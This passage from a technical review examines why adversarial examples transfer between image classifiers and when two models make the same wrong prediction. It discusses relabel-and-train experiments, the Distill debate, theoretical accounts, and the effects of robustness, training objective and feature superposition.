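| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | Those meant for the ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | Those meant for the VGG-16 | 10.2% | 71.0% |
| Two ResNet-18s | Those meant for the first | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| Two ResNet-18s | Those meant for the second | 59.2% | 58.9% |
| Two VGG-16s | Those meant for the first | 63.5% | 68.8% |
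| Two VGG-16s | Those meant for the second | 11.0% | 73.1% |

Most of these scores support the proposal. The pictures are identical in both training sets, and a randomly drawn t₁ gives almost no information about t₂, so a model that learns from both versions must be using two different sets of patterns in the same perturbations. This holds even for the pairs with a shared architecture. Their two networks started from the same initial weights and differed only in random details of training, such as the order of the pictures, yet the attack made them predict different chosen labels on 92.0% of pictures for the ResNets and 99.2% for the VGGs.

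The paper states that every accuracy exceeds the 10% expected from guessing, but guessing on 10,000 test pictures would give anything from about 9.4% to 10.6%, so 10.2% is chance level. The 11.0% is slightly too high to be luck but too low to be of practical interest. In both cases a new VGG-16 learned well from exactly the same data, so the features were present and the ResNet-18 did not learn them. ResNets can learn from perturbations aimed at a VGG, since a ResNet-18 reached 63.5% with the other VGG's labels. A training run may have failed, and several runs from different random starts would show whether it did.

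A small calculation by the same researchers illustrates how models that use the same features can still respond differently. Suppose an input consists of 1,000 numbers, each with mean 0.11·y and standard deviation 1, where y is the true class (+1 or −1). Model A gives the numbers weights from 1 to 1,000, and model B uses the same weights in reverse order. Both classify more than 99% of inputs correctly. If an attacker flips the sign of the mean for the first 500 numbers, model A is still right about 93% of the time because it gives those numbers less weight, while model B is right about 7% of the time. The example has only two classes, so it can only show one model being fooled while the other isn't, but Waseda and colleagues argue that the same reasoning extends to different mistakes when there are more classes.

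The main limitation is that the attack used the gradients of both models and aimed at two chosen labels. An ordinary transfer attack has access only to the surrogate and does not aim at the label the target model ends up giving. The experiment therefore establishes that two sets of class features in one perturbation can cause different mistakes. The "frog" answers in an ordinary transfer test might have this cause, or the target model might just have given its second-ranked class.

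### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The original paper prompted a debate in the online journal *Distill*. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of comments and replies. In the most direct challenge, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples from which a new model learns nothing useful.

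The method uses the surrogate f and ten more ResNet-18s, f₁ to f₁₀, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The attack minimises

L(f, x′, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

so it pushes the surrogate toward the intended label t while keeping the other ten models on the true class y. A direction that many networks associate with t would raise the second term, which leaves mostly directions peculiar to the surrogate. Nakkiran then measured how often a freshly trained ResNet-18 gave the intended label, and repeated the relabel-and-train test with next-class labels:

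| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Intended label, surrogate | Intended label, fresh ResNet-18 | Relabel-and-train, true labels | Relabel-and-train, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, limit of 8/255 per value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, same limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, length limit of 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, same limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

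The new attack almost always fools the surrogate but rarely transfers. A model trained on the resulting images learns to recognize the visible cats and dogs, but under their shifted labels. Bugs therefore exist alongside features, and the attack method affects which an analyst finds.

Nakkiran also constructed a dataset with no fragile patterns to exploit. Each picture is entirely black or entirely white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel value. When a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 training pictures, a change of 0.01 altered its prediction on almost every test picture. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

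In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they agreed bugs exist and had never claimed otherwise. Their argument requires only that standard attacks also exploit useful features, because those attacks would still work if every bug were fixed. They added that the new examples strengthen the link between features and transfer, because training on examples that don't transfer also doesn't teach a model useful features. The new training set also falls on the trend line of their comparison across architectures.

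That last argument is reasonable but weaker than it looks, because one change to the attack produced both effects. Making ten other networks keep predicting "cat" may also add cat features to the picture. With next-class labels, the new model is then trained on strengthened cat features labelled "deer", which would lower its accuracy on true labels even if some deer features remained. Repeating the test with random labels would remove this effect, since the extra cat features would occur equally often with every label.

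The results for the standard attack complicate the argument of Engstrom and colleagues, who cite the 43.7% and 16.2% in their own experiment as evidence that models prefer the perturbation's features to the visible ones. Under Nakkiran's per-value limit, even ordinary adversarial examples reverse that preference, 23.7% to 40.4%. The perturbations still taught the model something, because a model that relied only on the visible cues would score near zero on true labels. But how much a model learns from them evidently depends on the attack and the training settings, so a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of how many class features an attack adds.

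### Does the surrogate leak what it knows?

Two other comments accept that the new model learns something but dispute the source of what it learns. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) examined whether robust features can help predict the labels when those labels are assigned at random. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by only 0.1. Under random labels, the feature's correlation with the label starts at zero. The attack raises the feature by 0.1 when the label is "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 when the label is "dog", which creates a weak correlation that a new model can learn from. Under reversed labels, the correlation starts at −1 and rises only to −0.9, so the feature still points to the class opposite the assigned label.

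Goh measured this on CIFAR-10 with ten features from a robust linear classifier. A linear model restricted to these features reached 23.5% on the real test set after training on the randomly relabelled pictures, and 6.81% after training on the next-class version. The full CIFAR-10 score for random relabelling was 63.3%, so robust features could account for roughly a quarter of the accuracy above chance. Goh instead compares the 23.5% with 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet result. The estimate of a quarter is a minimum, because a deep network could probably extract more from the robust features. The next-class result still holds, and Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly explain most of it.

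*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proposes that perturbations contain features people can recognise, and that these partly explain why a new model can learn from the relabelled pictures. If so, "non-robust" may be the wrong name for some of the features the models share. The case for class features is unaffected, since a recognisable trace of a dog is also a feature of dogs.

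Wallace's objection in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019) matters more for label-level analysis. Wallace trained a model on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and it still generalised to the original test set. On this view, the relabel-and-train test is a special case of learning from another model's errors.

The authors' reply gives an example of how this can work. A moderately accurate model may associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". If an analyst keeps only such errors, every label is wrong, but the labels still link green backgrounds to frogs. A new model trained on them learns that link and classifies some real frogs correctly. Adversarial examples labelled by the surrogate might pass on its knowledge in the same way.

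Engstrom and colleagues answer that the test also works when the new model has a different architecture, so the new model can't be copying the surrogate's weights. It must be copying features, which is their own hypothesis. If the surrogate's errors came from useless patterns, a model trained on those errors would learn those patterns and do badly on real pictures. They also reject a comparison with linear models, because a modest number of labelled random points can fully determine a linear model, while deep networks have far more capacity. As evidence, they cite a failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise.

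This reply is convincing for the two original versions of the test. With random labels, the unaltered picture gives no information about the label, and with next-class labels it is misleading. Wallace's mechanism requires labels that the model chose itself, as in an untargeted attack. An analyst who relabels untargeted examples with the surrogate's wrong answers could therefore get a good score even if the perturbations contained no class features.

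Training a model on ordinary different mistakes, relabeled with the target model's answers, would have the same problem, because those answers would partly reflect what the original pictures look like. There would also be few training examples. In the single-surrogate CIFAR-10 attack described earlier, 250 of 5,000 pictures led to different mistakes, so at that rate the full training set of 50,000 would supply about 2,500.

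### A theory of learning from perturbations

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, gave the first mathematical account of why the test works. They studied a network with one hidden layer and two classes, +1 and −1, trained for an unlimited time on pictures that are nearly orthogonal, meaning that they have almost no overlap with one another. Earlier work had proved that such a network draws the same boundary as a linear classifier:

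f(z) = ⟨w, z⟩, with w = Σ λₙ yₙ xₙ

Here z is a test picture, the angle brackets multiply two pictures value by value and add up the results, xₙ and yₙ are the training pictures and their labels, and each λₙ is a positive weight. So w is a weighted sum of all the pictures in one class minus a weighted sum of those in the other. The best perturbation of length ε toward an intended label tₙ moves the picture along w:

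ηₙ = ε · tₙ · w / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Every perturbation therefore contains a faint blend of the whole training set.

A new network trained on the pairs (xₙ + ηₙ, tₙ) also has a linear boundary, which adds up label times picture. For the perturbation, label times picture is tₙ · ηₙ = ε · w/‖w‖, because tₙ² is always 1. The label cancels, so every example pushes the new network in the same direction. For the original picture, the product is tₙ · xₙ, whose sign is random. The new boundary is

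Σ λ′ₙ tₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩ / Σ λ′ₙ + ε · f(z) / ‖w‖

where λ′ₙ are the new network's weights. The first term comes from the mislabelled pictures and the second is a scaled copy of the surrogate. With 10,000 random signs, the positive and negative labels cancel to a surplus of about 100, so the average effect of the pictures shrinks to about a hundredth while the effect of the perturbations doesn't shrink. Kumano and colleagues prove that with enough data the second term wins for most test pictures. The exceptions are those that closely resemble a few training pictures.

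They also placed perturbations on pure noise, which removes any chance that a frog picture relabelled "horse" has a horse in the background. The theory predicts that this should work even better. With a limit on overall length, their experiments gave:

| Dataset | Random labels | Next-class labels | Perturbations on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
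| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |

On CIFAR-10 the noise version failed completely. The researchers suggest that noise differs too much from photographs for a network to learn anything transferable from it. Perturbations that changed only a few pixels of real CIFAR-10 pictures still gave 54.9% with random labels, so class features need not be spread over the whole picture.

The assumptions are restrictive because near-orthogonality forces the perturbation to be smaller than practical ones by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of training pictures. A second paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024, revised January 2025), removes this condition. It allows any data distribution, any perturbation size and a standard one-step attack, but requires a very wide hidden layer. The perturbation is then a weighted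 sum of the training pictures plus a remainder of limited size. The new network agrees with the surrogate on a test picture if two boundaries computed from the training data put the picture in the same class and it lies far enough from both.

The required width grows at least with the square of the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, that square is about 9.4 million, before other factors. In the researchers' experiments on artificial data, about 100 hidden units were enough. The proof also relies on "lazy" training, in which the weights barely move from their random starting values. Networks used in practice usually learn new internal features, so the theorem may describe a different process from the one in a ResNet.

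Both papers prove that the new network copies the surrogate's decisions, whether or not those decisions are correct. This result fits Ilyas and colleagues' account and Wallace's equally well. The theory covers only two classes, which allow only one wrong label, so it does not yet explain why two models choose "dog" over "frog".

### A per-class version and its controls

The accuracies above are averages over all classes, which can hide large differences between classes. To test a claim about matches on "dog", the analyst needs the new model's accuracy on real dogs and a table of the labels it gives to the dogs it misclassifies. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test pictures per class, so the margin of error for each class is about 3 percentage points. Differences between training runs may well be larger, so each result should come from several runs.

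Raw accuracy overstates how well a model has learned a class if the model overuses that label. In an invented example, the new model recognises 40% of real frogs but gives the label "frog" to 25% of all test pictures. It recognises 38% of trucks and uses "truck" for only 6% of pictures. Accuracy exceeds the rate of label use by 15 points for frogs and 32 for trucks, so the model learned much more about trucks from the perturbations.

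The new model can also score well on a class by elimination. If it learns nine classes from their perturbations, it may label everything else "dog" and get many real dogs right, even if the perturbations toward "dog" contain no dog features. To measure this, the analyst can replace the perturbations with noise only in the pictures labelled "dog" and train again. Any remaining accuracy on dogs did not come from dog features in the perturbations.

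Other controls apply to the whole training set:

| Control | What it removes | Expected accuracy with random labels on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels among the perturbed pictures | The link between each perturbation and its label | About 10% |
| Keep the labels but use noise of equal length | The perturbation's direction | About 10%, and more if the labels themselves leak information |
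| Attack a hardened surrogate instead | Most non-robust features | 25.2% in Ilyas and colleagues' test |
| Train a fresh architecture | Quirks that the new model and the surrogate share by design | Above 10% if the features are useful more generally |

The noise control answers Wallace's objection. When the labels come from an untargeted attack, a model trained on noisy pictures with those labels shows how much the labels alone can teach, and only accuracy above that level is evidence about the perturbations. The test also needs more than one fresh architecture. In Waseda and colleagues' experiment, the VGG-16 reached 71.0% accuracy, while the ResNet-18 reached 10.2% on the same pictures. An analyst who tried only the ResNet-18 would have concluded that the perturbations carried no features of the second label.

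Ilyas and colleagues point out that accuracy on held-out pictures from the relabelled set can't predict accuracy on real ones, so they report the accuracy at the end of training instead of the best value reached during it. An analyst who tries many training settings and keeps the one with the best real-test score will overstate the result, unless they tune the controls in the same way.

The analyst can use per-class scores to check whether the classes that are easiest to learn from perturbations are also the ones on which two models most often agree. With ten classes, this test has little statistical power, since the rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.65 to be clearly different from zero.

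A more direct test would split the perturbed pictures into two training sets of equal size, one with pictures that both models gave the intended label and one with pictures that fooled only the surrogate. If the models agree because they share class features, a new model should learn more from the first set. At the rate in Waseda and colleagues' single-surrogate attack, 50,000 pictures would yield about 4,300 on which both models make the same mistake, enough for a small training set. Both sets would need their own noise control because this selection favours labels that already suited the picture.

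## Changing what the two models have in common

The relabel-and-train test can show that a perturbation carries class features, but not that those features make two models both answer "dog". An experimenter can test that link by changing how much the models have in common and counting the matching labels again. The experimenter can vary the training data, the initial weights, the architecture, the learning objective (the quantity that training tries to improve) and how well the models resist small perturbations. If shared features cause the models to make the same mistakes, the same-mistake share should rise when a change makes their features more similar and fall when it makes them less similar.

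The result is clear only if one factor changes at a time. Replacing a ResNet with a transformer usually changes the training recipe and the accuracy too, and a less accurate target model makes more errors whatever features it uses. Changing the target model gives a clearer comparison than changing the surrogate, because the perturbed images stay the same. Even then, a resistant target model misclassifies only the images that are easiest to disturb, so two target models are best compared on images that fool both.

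Erasure is harder to rule out because two models with similar features also tend to rank the classes of a clean picture in the same order. They will therefore share more runner-up labels and agree more often, even if the perturbation adds no features. Experiments with random intended labels largely avoid this problem. In other experiments, the analyst needs to report how often each pair of models shares a runner-up label.

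### From different architectures to earlier copies of one network

Waseda and colleagues compared each surrogate with target models of varying similarity to it. They used three datasets with ten classes each: Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which has larger photographs but only 5,000 training images. For Fashion-MNIST they built four small networks, and for the other two datasets they used five architectures from the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families. They trained each architecture three times, twice from the same initial weights and once from different ones. They also used copies of each surrogate, saved earlier in its training, as target models.

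To put the target models in order of similarity, they moved each of 1,000 pictures along the surrogate's gradient and measured how far it had to go before each model's label changed. With d(F, x) as that distance for model F and picture x, the difference between two models is

Dist(F₁, F₂) = average of |d(F₁, x) − d(F₂, x)|

If the surrogate's label changes after a distance of 0.3 and the target model's after 0.5, the picture contributes a difference of 0.2 to the average. The fooled rate and the same-mistake ratio were higher within an architecture family, and higher still for earlier copies of the surrogate. The correlation between Dist and the same-mistake ratio was below −0.90 in every case in the main comparison.

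However, Dist uses the direction of the surrogate's own untargeted attack, so a small value almost guarantees that the attack will fool the target model. Dist is therefore not an independent measure of similarity, and part of the correlation arises only because easily fooled target models make more mistakes of every kind, including same mistakes.

The correlation of more than 0.99 between the fooled rate and the same-mistake ratio, mentioned earlier, could arise even if the same-mistake share fell. Take four invented target models:

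| Fooled rate | Same-mistake share | Same-mistake ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 18% |
| 40% | 80% | 32% |
| 60% | 75% | 45% |
| 80% | 70% | 56% |

The correlation between the first and last columns is 0.999, but the models fooled most often are the least likely to agree with the surrogate when fooled. If shared features cause same mistakes, the middle column should rise with similarity. Waseda and colleagues do report that same mistakes make up most of the fooled rate, far more than the one in nine expected from uniform guessing. This is evidence that the models agree, but it doesn't establish that they agree more as they become more alike.

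Most surprisingly, even when two networks had the same architecture and initial weights, targeted one-step attacks on STL-10 led them to make different mistakes on about 20% of the examples that fooled the surrogate. A network and earlier copies of itself also made different mistakes.

Waseda and colleagues conclude that random details of training are enough to make two networks use non-robust features differently, and their relabel-and-train results support this. But the difference may be very small. If the surrogate assigns a perturbed picture a probability of 0.41 for "dog" and 0.40 for "frog", almost any change to the weights could reverse the order. One-step attacks probably produce many such near-ties, because they can't adjust the perturbation after the first step. To check, an analyst could record the gap between the surrogate's top two probabilities, and how often the target model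 ranked the surrogate's top label second. If it nearly always ranked that label second, the two networks probably respond to much the same features.

### Larger perturbations

Waseda and colleagues gradually raised the limit on perturbation size on CIFAR-10. The same-mistake ratio went up, while the different-mistake ratio stayed almost constant or rose. If different mistakes came only from weak perturbations, a stronger push toward one class should have removed them. They infer that the two models' responses are misaligned in a way that larger perturbations cannot fix.

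The choice of measure matters here too. If the same-mistake ratio rises from 20% to 60% while the different-mistake ratio stays at 10%, different mistakes fall from a third of joint errors to a seventh. The models therefore agree more often when both err.

The ratio can also stay constant while the results for many individual pictures change. As the perturbation grows, the two models may start making the same mistake on some pictures where their mistakes had differed, while other pictures begin to fool the target model and produce different mistakes. Larger perturbations also fool the surrogate on more pictures, so the set of examples changes. Tracking each picture across all perturbation sizes would show whether the same pictures keep producing different mistakes, as expected if the misalignment is lasting.

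### Opposite weights on the same features

In the earlier linear example from the supplement by Waseda and colleagues, model A has weights from 1 to 1,000 on 1,000 weak features, and model B has the same weights in reverse order. Each model's prediction is the sign of its weighted sum.

For an input with y = +1, each feature has mean 0.11, so the average total is 0.11 × 500,500, or about 55,000, in both models. The total has a standard deviation of √(1² + 2² + … + 1,000²), or about 18,300. The average is therefore about three standard deviations above zero, which is why both models are accurate.

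Now reverse the mean of the first 500 features. In model A these have a combined weight of 125,250, against 375,250 for the rest, so the average total becomes

0.11 × (375,250 − 125,250) = 27,500

This is 1.5 standard deviations above zero, so model A's accuracy is about 93%. In model B the two combined weights are swapped and the average total is −27,500, so its accuracy is about 7%.

Waseda and colleagues chose by hand which half to reverse, and a real attack on model B would not separate the two models as sharply. The best perturbation of the same overall length changes every feature in proportion to B's weights. It would leave model B right on about 3% of inputs and model A right on about 71%. If the limit instead applies to each feature separately, the best attack reverses all 1,000 features and fools both models almost every time. How much a difference in weights limits transfer therefore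 depends on how the perturbation's size is limited, as well as on the models.

The two models can misclassify the same picture in different ways only if there is a third class, which this example lacks. So suppose that a picture contains three groups of weak features, for cats, dogs and frogs, with no noise. Both models leave the cat total unchanged. Model A multiplies the dog total by 1.2 and the frog total by 0.8, and model B swaps these two multipliers.

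| Picture | Totals for cat, dog, frog | Model A's scores | Model B's scores | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 1, 0.2, 0.2 | 1, 0.24, 0.16 | 1, 0.16, 0.24 | Both "cat" |
| Fewer cat features, more dog features | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.72, 0.16 | 0.2, 0.48, 0.24 | Both "dog" |
| Fewer cat features, more dog and frog features | 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.72, 0.48 | 0.2, 0.48, 0.72 | "Dog" and "frog" |
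| Cat features erased, nothing added | 0, 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0.24, 0.16 | 0, 0.16, 0.24 | "Dog" and "frog" |

An untargeted one-step attack on model A would produce something like the third picture. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so it ignores the difference between the weights of the dog and frog features and raises both by the full allowance. An ordinary attack on one model could therefore add features of two classes without targeting either label.

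The last picture gives the same pair of labels with no added features. In both cases each model's wrong label is its own runner-up on the clean picture, so neither the labels nor the clean rankings can distinguish the two explanations. The sketch also fits untargeted attacks better than targeted ones, and the 20% figure for STL-10 came from targeted attacks. An attack that aims model A at "dog" would lower the frog features, which favours the same mistake.

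### Training data that teach different features

These calculations assume a difference between the models. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) created such a difference by changing the training data. They trained two classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. One was linear, and the other was quadratic, meaning that it could also use products of pairs of pixel values. Both were more than 98% accurate, and more than 60% of one-step adversarial examples transferred between them.

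The researchers then altered two pixels at the centre of every picture so that they had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. The product of the two pixels now identified the digit perfectly, although neither pixel was informative alone. A linear model can't use a product, so it kept using the digit's shape, while the quadratic model learned the new signal.

After this change, both models were still easy to attack directly. Ordinary one-step examples fooled the linear model, and changing the signs of the central pixels fooled the quadratic one. But neither perturbation transferred, and fooling both models required combining the two perturbations.

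This is strong evidence that transfer depends on shared features, because only the data changed and the two designs stayed the same. But the planted signal is extreme, since real data rarely contain a perfect cue that only one of two models can detect. The experiment also measured only errors, because with two classes there is just one possible wrong label. A version with ten digits could plant a cue for each class and check whether the models' wrong labels diverge as they come to depend on different cues.

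The same paper also tests a perturbation computed without any surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues moved each picture along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, away from its own class. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for the linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for the quadratic model, and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, but only from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. So models of different designs can share a weakness that comes directly from the data.

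Tramèr and colleagues extended this to all ten digits by moving each picture toward the average of a chosen wrong class. Accuracy ranged from 2% for the linear model to 66% for the convolutional one. They had an intended label for every picture but reported only accuracy, so the result doesn't show how often the models gave that label.

*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) separately varies whether the surrogate and target models match in training data source, class balance and architecture, which gives eight combinations. The gradient-based attacks it tested worked better in the four combinations where the architectures matched. It compares attack success, so it does not establish whether a shared architecture also makes the two models predict the same wrong label.

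### Different learning objectives

Two models can train on the same pictures and learn different things. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised training, which rewards the correct label, with three objectives that use no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal descriptions to two altered versions of one picture. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion modelling trains it to remove noise. The researchers added a linear classifier to each trained network so it could classify images, then attacked all of them with the same cross-entropy loss.

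Adversarial examples transferred well among three supervised networks with different architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3), but poorly between networks with different training objectives. The most informative pair is a supervised and a contrastive ResNet-50, because they differ in objective but have the same architecture. Li and colleagues conclude that the objective influences transfer much more than the architecture does.

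The study measured transfer by the target model's accuracy, so this result, too, shows only how often the target is wrong, not which wrong class it predicts. When the contrastive network is fooled, it might predict the same wrong class as the supervised network as often as another supervised network would, or hardly ever. If poor transfer comes from a lack of shared class features, the contrastive network's same-mistake share under random intended labels should also be lower.

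Li and colleagues conclude more broadly that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one objective, not real features. They made versions of CIFAR-10 that contained only the robust or only the non-robust features of a supervised model. They then trained networks with different objectives on each version and divided their accuracy by the accuracy from training on ordinary images. For the worst-performing objective, this ratio was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust ones.

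That conclusion is too strong. In the non-robust version, a picture that looks like one image carries faint features of another. The labels direct supervised training toward the faint features, but an objective without labels does not favor them over the visible content. A network trained without labels may therefore ignore a pattern that is still useful under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, which requires only that a feature predict the class. Both readings are still compatible with the poor transfer between networks with different objectives, since on either reading those networks learn fewer features in common.

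### Surrogates that resist small perturbations

Robustness is the factor with the best label-level evidence. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, attacked versions of one architecture, ResNet-50, that differed in how large a perturbation they had been trained to withstand. They took 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one from each class, and gave each a random intended label so that every class served as the target once. The attack ran for 300 steps with the usual limit of 16/255. The table lists how often each target model gave the intended label, depending on the length of perturbation used in the surrogate's training:

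| Target model | Standard surrogate | Trained with length 0.1 | Trained with length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

A perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each colour value by only about 0.07 on the scale of 0 to 255. Yet training a surrogate to withstand perturbations of this length quadrupled the attack success rate on ResNet-50 V2 and raised it more than eightfold on ViT, a transformer. CLIP differs in objective as well as architecture, since it is trained to match pictures with written descriptions.

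Runner-up labels can't explain these rates, because the intended labels were chosen at random from hundreds of classes. However, the rates are measured over all the adversarial examples, not just those the target models misclassified. The study did not report how often the target models gave some other wrong label in the targeted tests, so the same-mistake share can't be calculated.

Springer and colleagues suggest that the result occurs because slightly robust networks learn features that every standard network also uses, while two standard networks may have few features in common. To test this, they perturbed each of 990 pictures until the surrogate's internal features resembled those of a chosen picture from another class. They then measured how similar the target model's internal features were for the perturbed picture and the chosen one, on a scale where 1 means that the features point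 in the same direction.

For the network Xception, the similarity was 0.462 with a standard surrogate, 0.594 with one trained at length 0.1 and 0.404 with one trained at length 5. For ViT, it rose from 0.066 to a peak of 0.206 and fell back to 0.086. Both peaks came at roughly the level of robustness that made targeted attacks most successful. The similarities are comparable only within one target model. For CLIP, the similarity was 0.529 even with the standard surrogate, whose attacks almost never made CLIP predict the intended label. Perhaps it was this high because CLIP's features for any two pictures are fairly similar.

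Changing the surrogate also changes the perturbations, so slightly robust surrogates might just produce stronger attacks. A further test by Springer and colleagues makes this less likely. They used the same surrogates against target models hardened with perturbations of length 3. Examples from the standard surrogate did not transfer to these models, and success increased with the surrogate's robustness. Against standard convolutional models, success fell once the surrogate's robustness passed about 0.1. If some surrogates just produced stronger attacks, the same ones should do best against every target, whereas overlap between the models' features predicts that the best surrogate depends on the target.

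*Defense That Attacks* found a related pattern in untargeted attacks. It used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as target models, each in a standard and a hardened version. The average accuracy of the target models on the perturbed pictures was:

| | Hardened target models | Standard target models |
|---|---|---|
| **Hardened surrogates** | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| **Standard surrogates** | 48.09% | 32.88% |

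Lower accuracy means more transfer, so hardened surrogates were better against both kinds of target model, and their advantage was far larger against hardened targets. Most of the hardened models mislabel between 31% and 43% of clean ImageNet pictures, and the benchmark did not remove those pictures. This inflates the errors in the left column but can't explain the 35-point gap within it, since both rows use the same target models. The study's proposed explanation is that hardened models share features, such as the head and legs of an ostrich. If so, these pairs should have a high same-mistake share, but the study recorded only accuracy, and nobody has yet reported that share.

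The models in these cases may share visible patterns. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021), the same researchers propose that many non-robust features are small parts of larger, recognisable ones, such as the whiskers of a cat. They trained networks on relabelled adversarial examples and tested them on pictures rebuilt to contain only the features of a robust network. When the labels were shifted by a fixed rule, so that visible cues pointed to the wrong class, accuracy was 22% to 24% on a set of nine ImageNet classes, against about 11% for guessing. On CIFAR-10 it was only 11% to 14%, against 10% for guessing. The idea would explain why a slightly robust surrogate works so well, since it would perturb whole patterns, including the fragile parts that other networks use, though the CIFAR-10 effect is too small to account for much.

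### Overlapping directions inside a network

Two networks might detect the same things in a picture but respond differently to a perturbation because they store the information differently. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) study this possibility in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. A layer with two dimensions, meaning two internal numbers, has room for only two directions at right angles. If it has to represent seven classes, their directions must overlap, and extra evidence for one class will raise or lower the scores of others.

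In a linear network, the overlaps determine the best attack. If the matrix W turns the input into internal numbers, and w_cat and w_dog are the directions that the network uses to score those classes, the best perturbation of a given length for raising "dog" relative to "cat" is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_dog − w_cat)

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. Rotating all of a network's internal directions together leaves this result unchanged, so two networks with the same arrangement of classes are vulnerable to the same perturbation. In artificial tasks, the perturbations that ordinary attacks found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the formula, where 1 would mean an identical direction.

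The researchers then varied the arrangement through the training data. Each input listed the evidence for every class, and the correct answer was the class with the most. They changed only which classes tended to have evidence at the same time, and compared 45 pairs of networks in each condition:

| Evidence in the training data | Similarity of class arrangements (six classes) | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
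| Independent for every class | 0.18 | 5% |
| Linked within pairs of classes | 0.47 | 33% |
| Linked between neighbours on a circle | 0.92 | 98% |

Transfer rose with the similarity of the arrangements, and little else could explain the rise because architecture and objective were the same throughout. Transfer varied a lot between pairs in the middle condition, with a standard deviation of 18 points. The attacks were untargeted, and any change from the correct prediction counted as success, so the 98% doesn't measure how often the networks gave the same wrong label.

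A small calculation with two models shows how the arrangement could affect the label. Stevinson and colleagues describe these models to make a different point. Each model has two internal numbers and three classes, called cat, dog and frog here. In both models, the directions for cat and dog are at right angles. The frog direction lies halfway between them in model A, and 45 degrees from cat on the side away from dog in model B. Both models classify a pure example of each class correctly.

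Model A's best attack for turning a cat into a dog replaces an amount t of cat evidence with dog evidence. In both models, the cat score is then 1 − t and the dog score is t. The frog score stays at 0.71 in model A but becomes 0.71 × (1 − 2t) in model B.

| Amount replaced | Model A's label | Model B's label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Cat | Cat | Attack fails on A |
| 0.4 | Frog | Cat | Unfooled |
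| 0.6 | Frog | Dog | Different mistake |
| 0.8 | Dog | Dog | Same mistake |

The two models receive the same evidence and differ only in the position of "frog." As the perturbation grows, the picture passes through all three outcomes. With many pictures at different distances from the boundaries, some would enter the different-mistake range as others left it. This could keep the overall ratio constant, as in Waseda and colleagues' experiment with larger perturbations.

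Real image classifiers show some signs of the same mechanism. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the final scores. One attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. Across attacks, the predicted and actual effects on classes other than the original and new labels had a correlation of 0.89 when the layer output two numbers, but only 0.16 when it output ten, one for each class. Networks with no narrow layer reached 0.79 when trained with a strong penalty on large weights, which compresses the internal features.

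Transformers trained from different random starts had similar patterns of overlap between classes, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. If these overlaps also determine which wrong class an attacked model predicts, pairs of models with more similar patterns should have a higher same-mistake share. This prediction still needs to be tested on pairs, because the transformer results concern attacks on one network at a time.

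## Binary detectors, different label sets, language models and people

The same-mistake share requires two models that choose from the same list of at least three labels. Many transfer tests don't meet this condition. A faked-image detector has only two labels, and two companies' classifiers may use different lists. A language model can answer in its own words, and a person in an experiment chooses from whatever labels the experimenter offers.

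### Two classes

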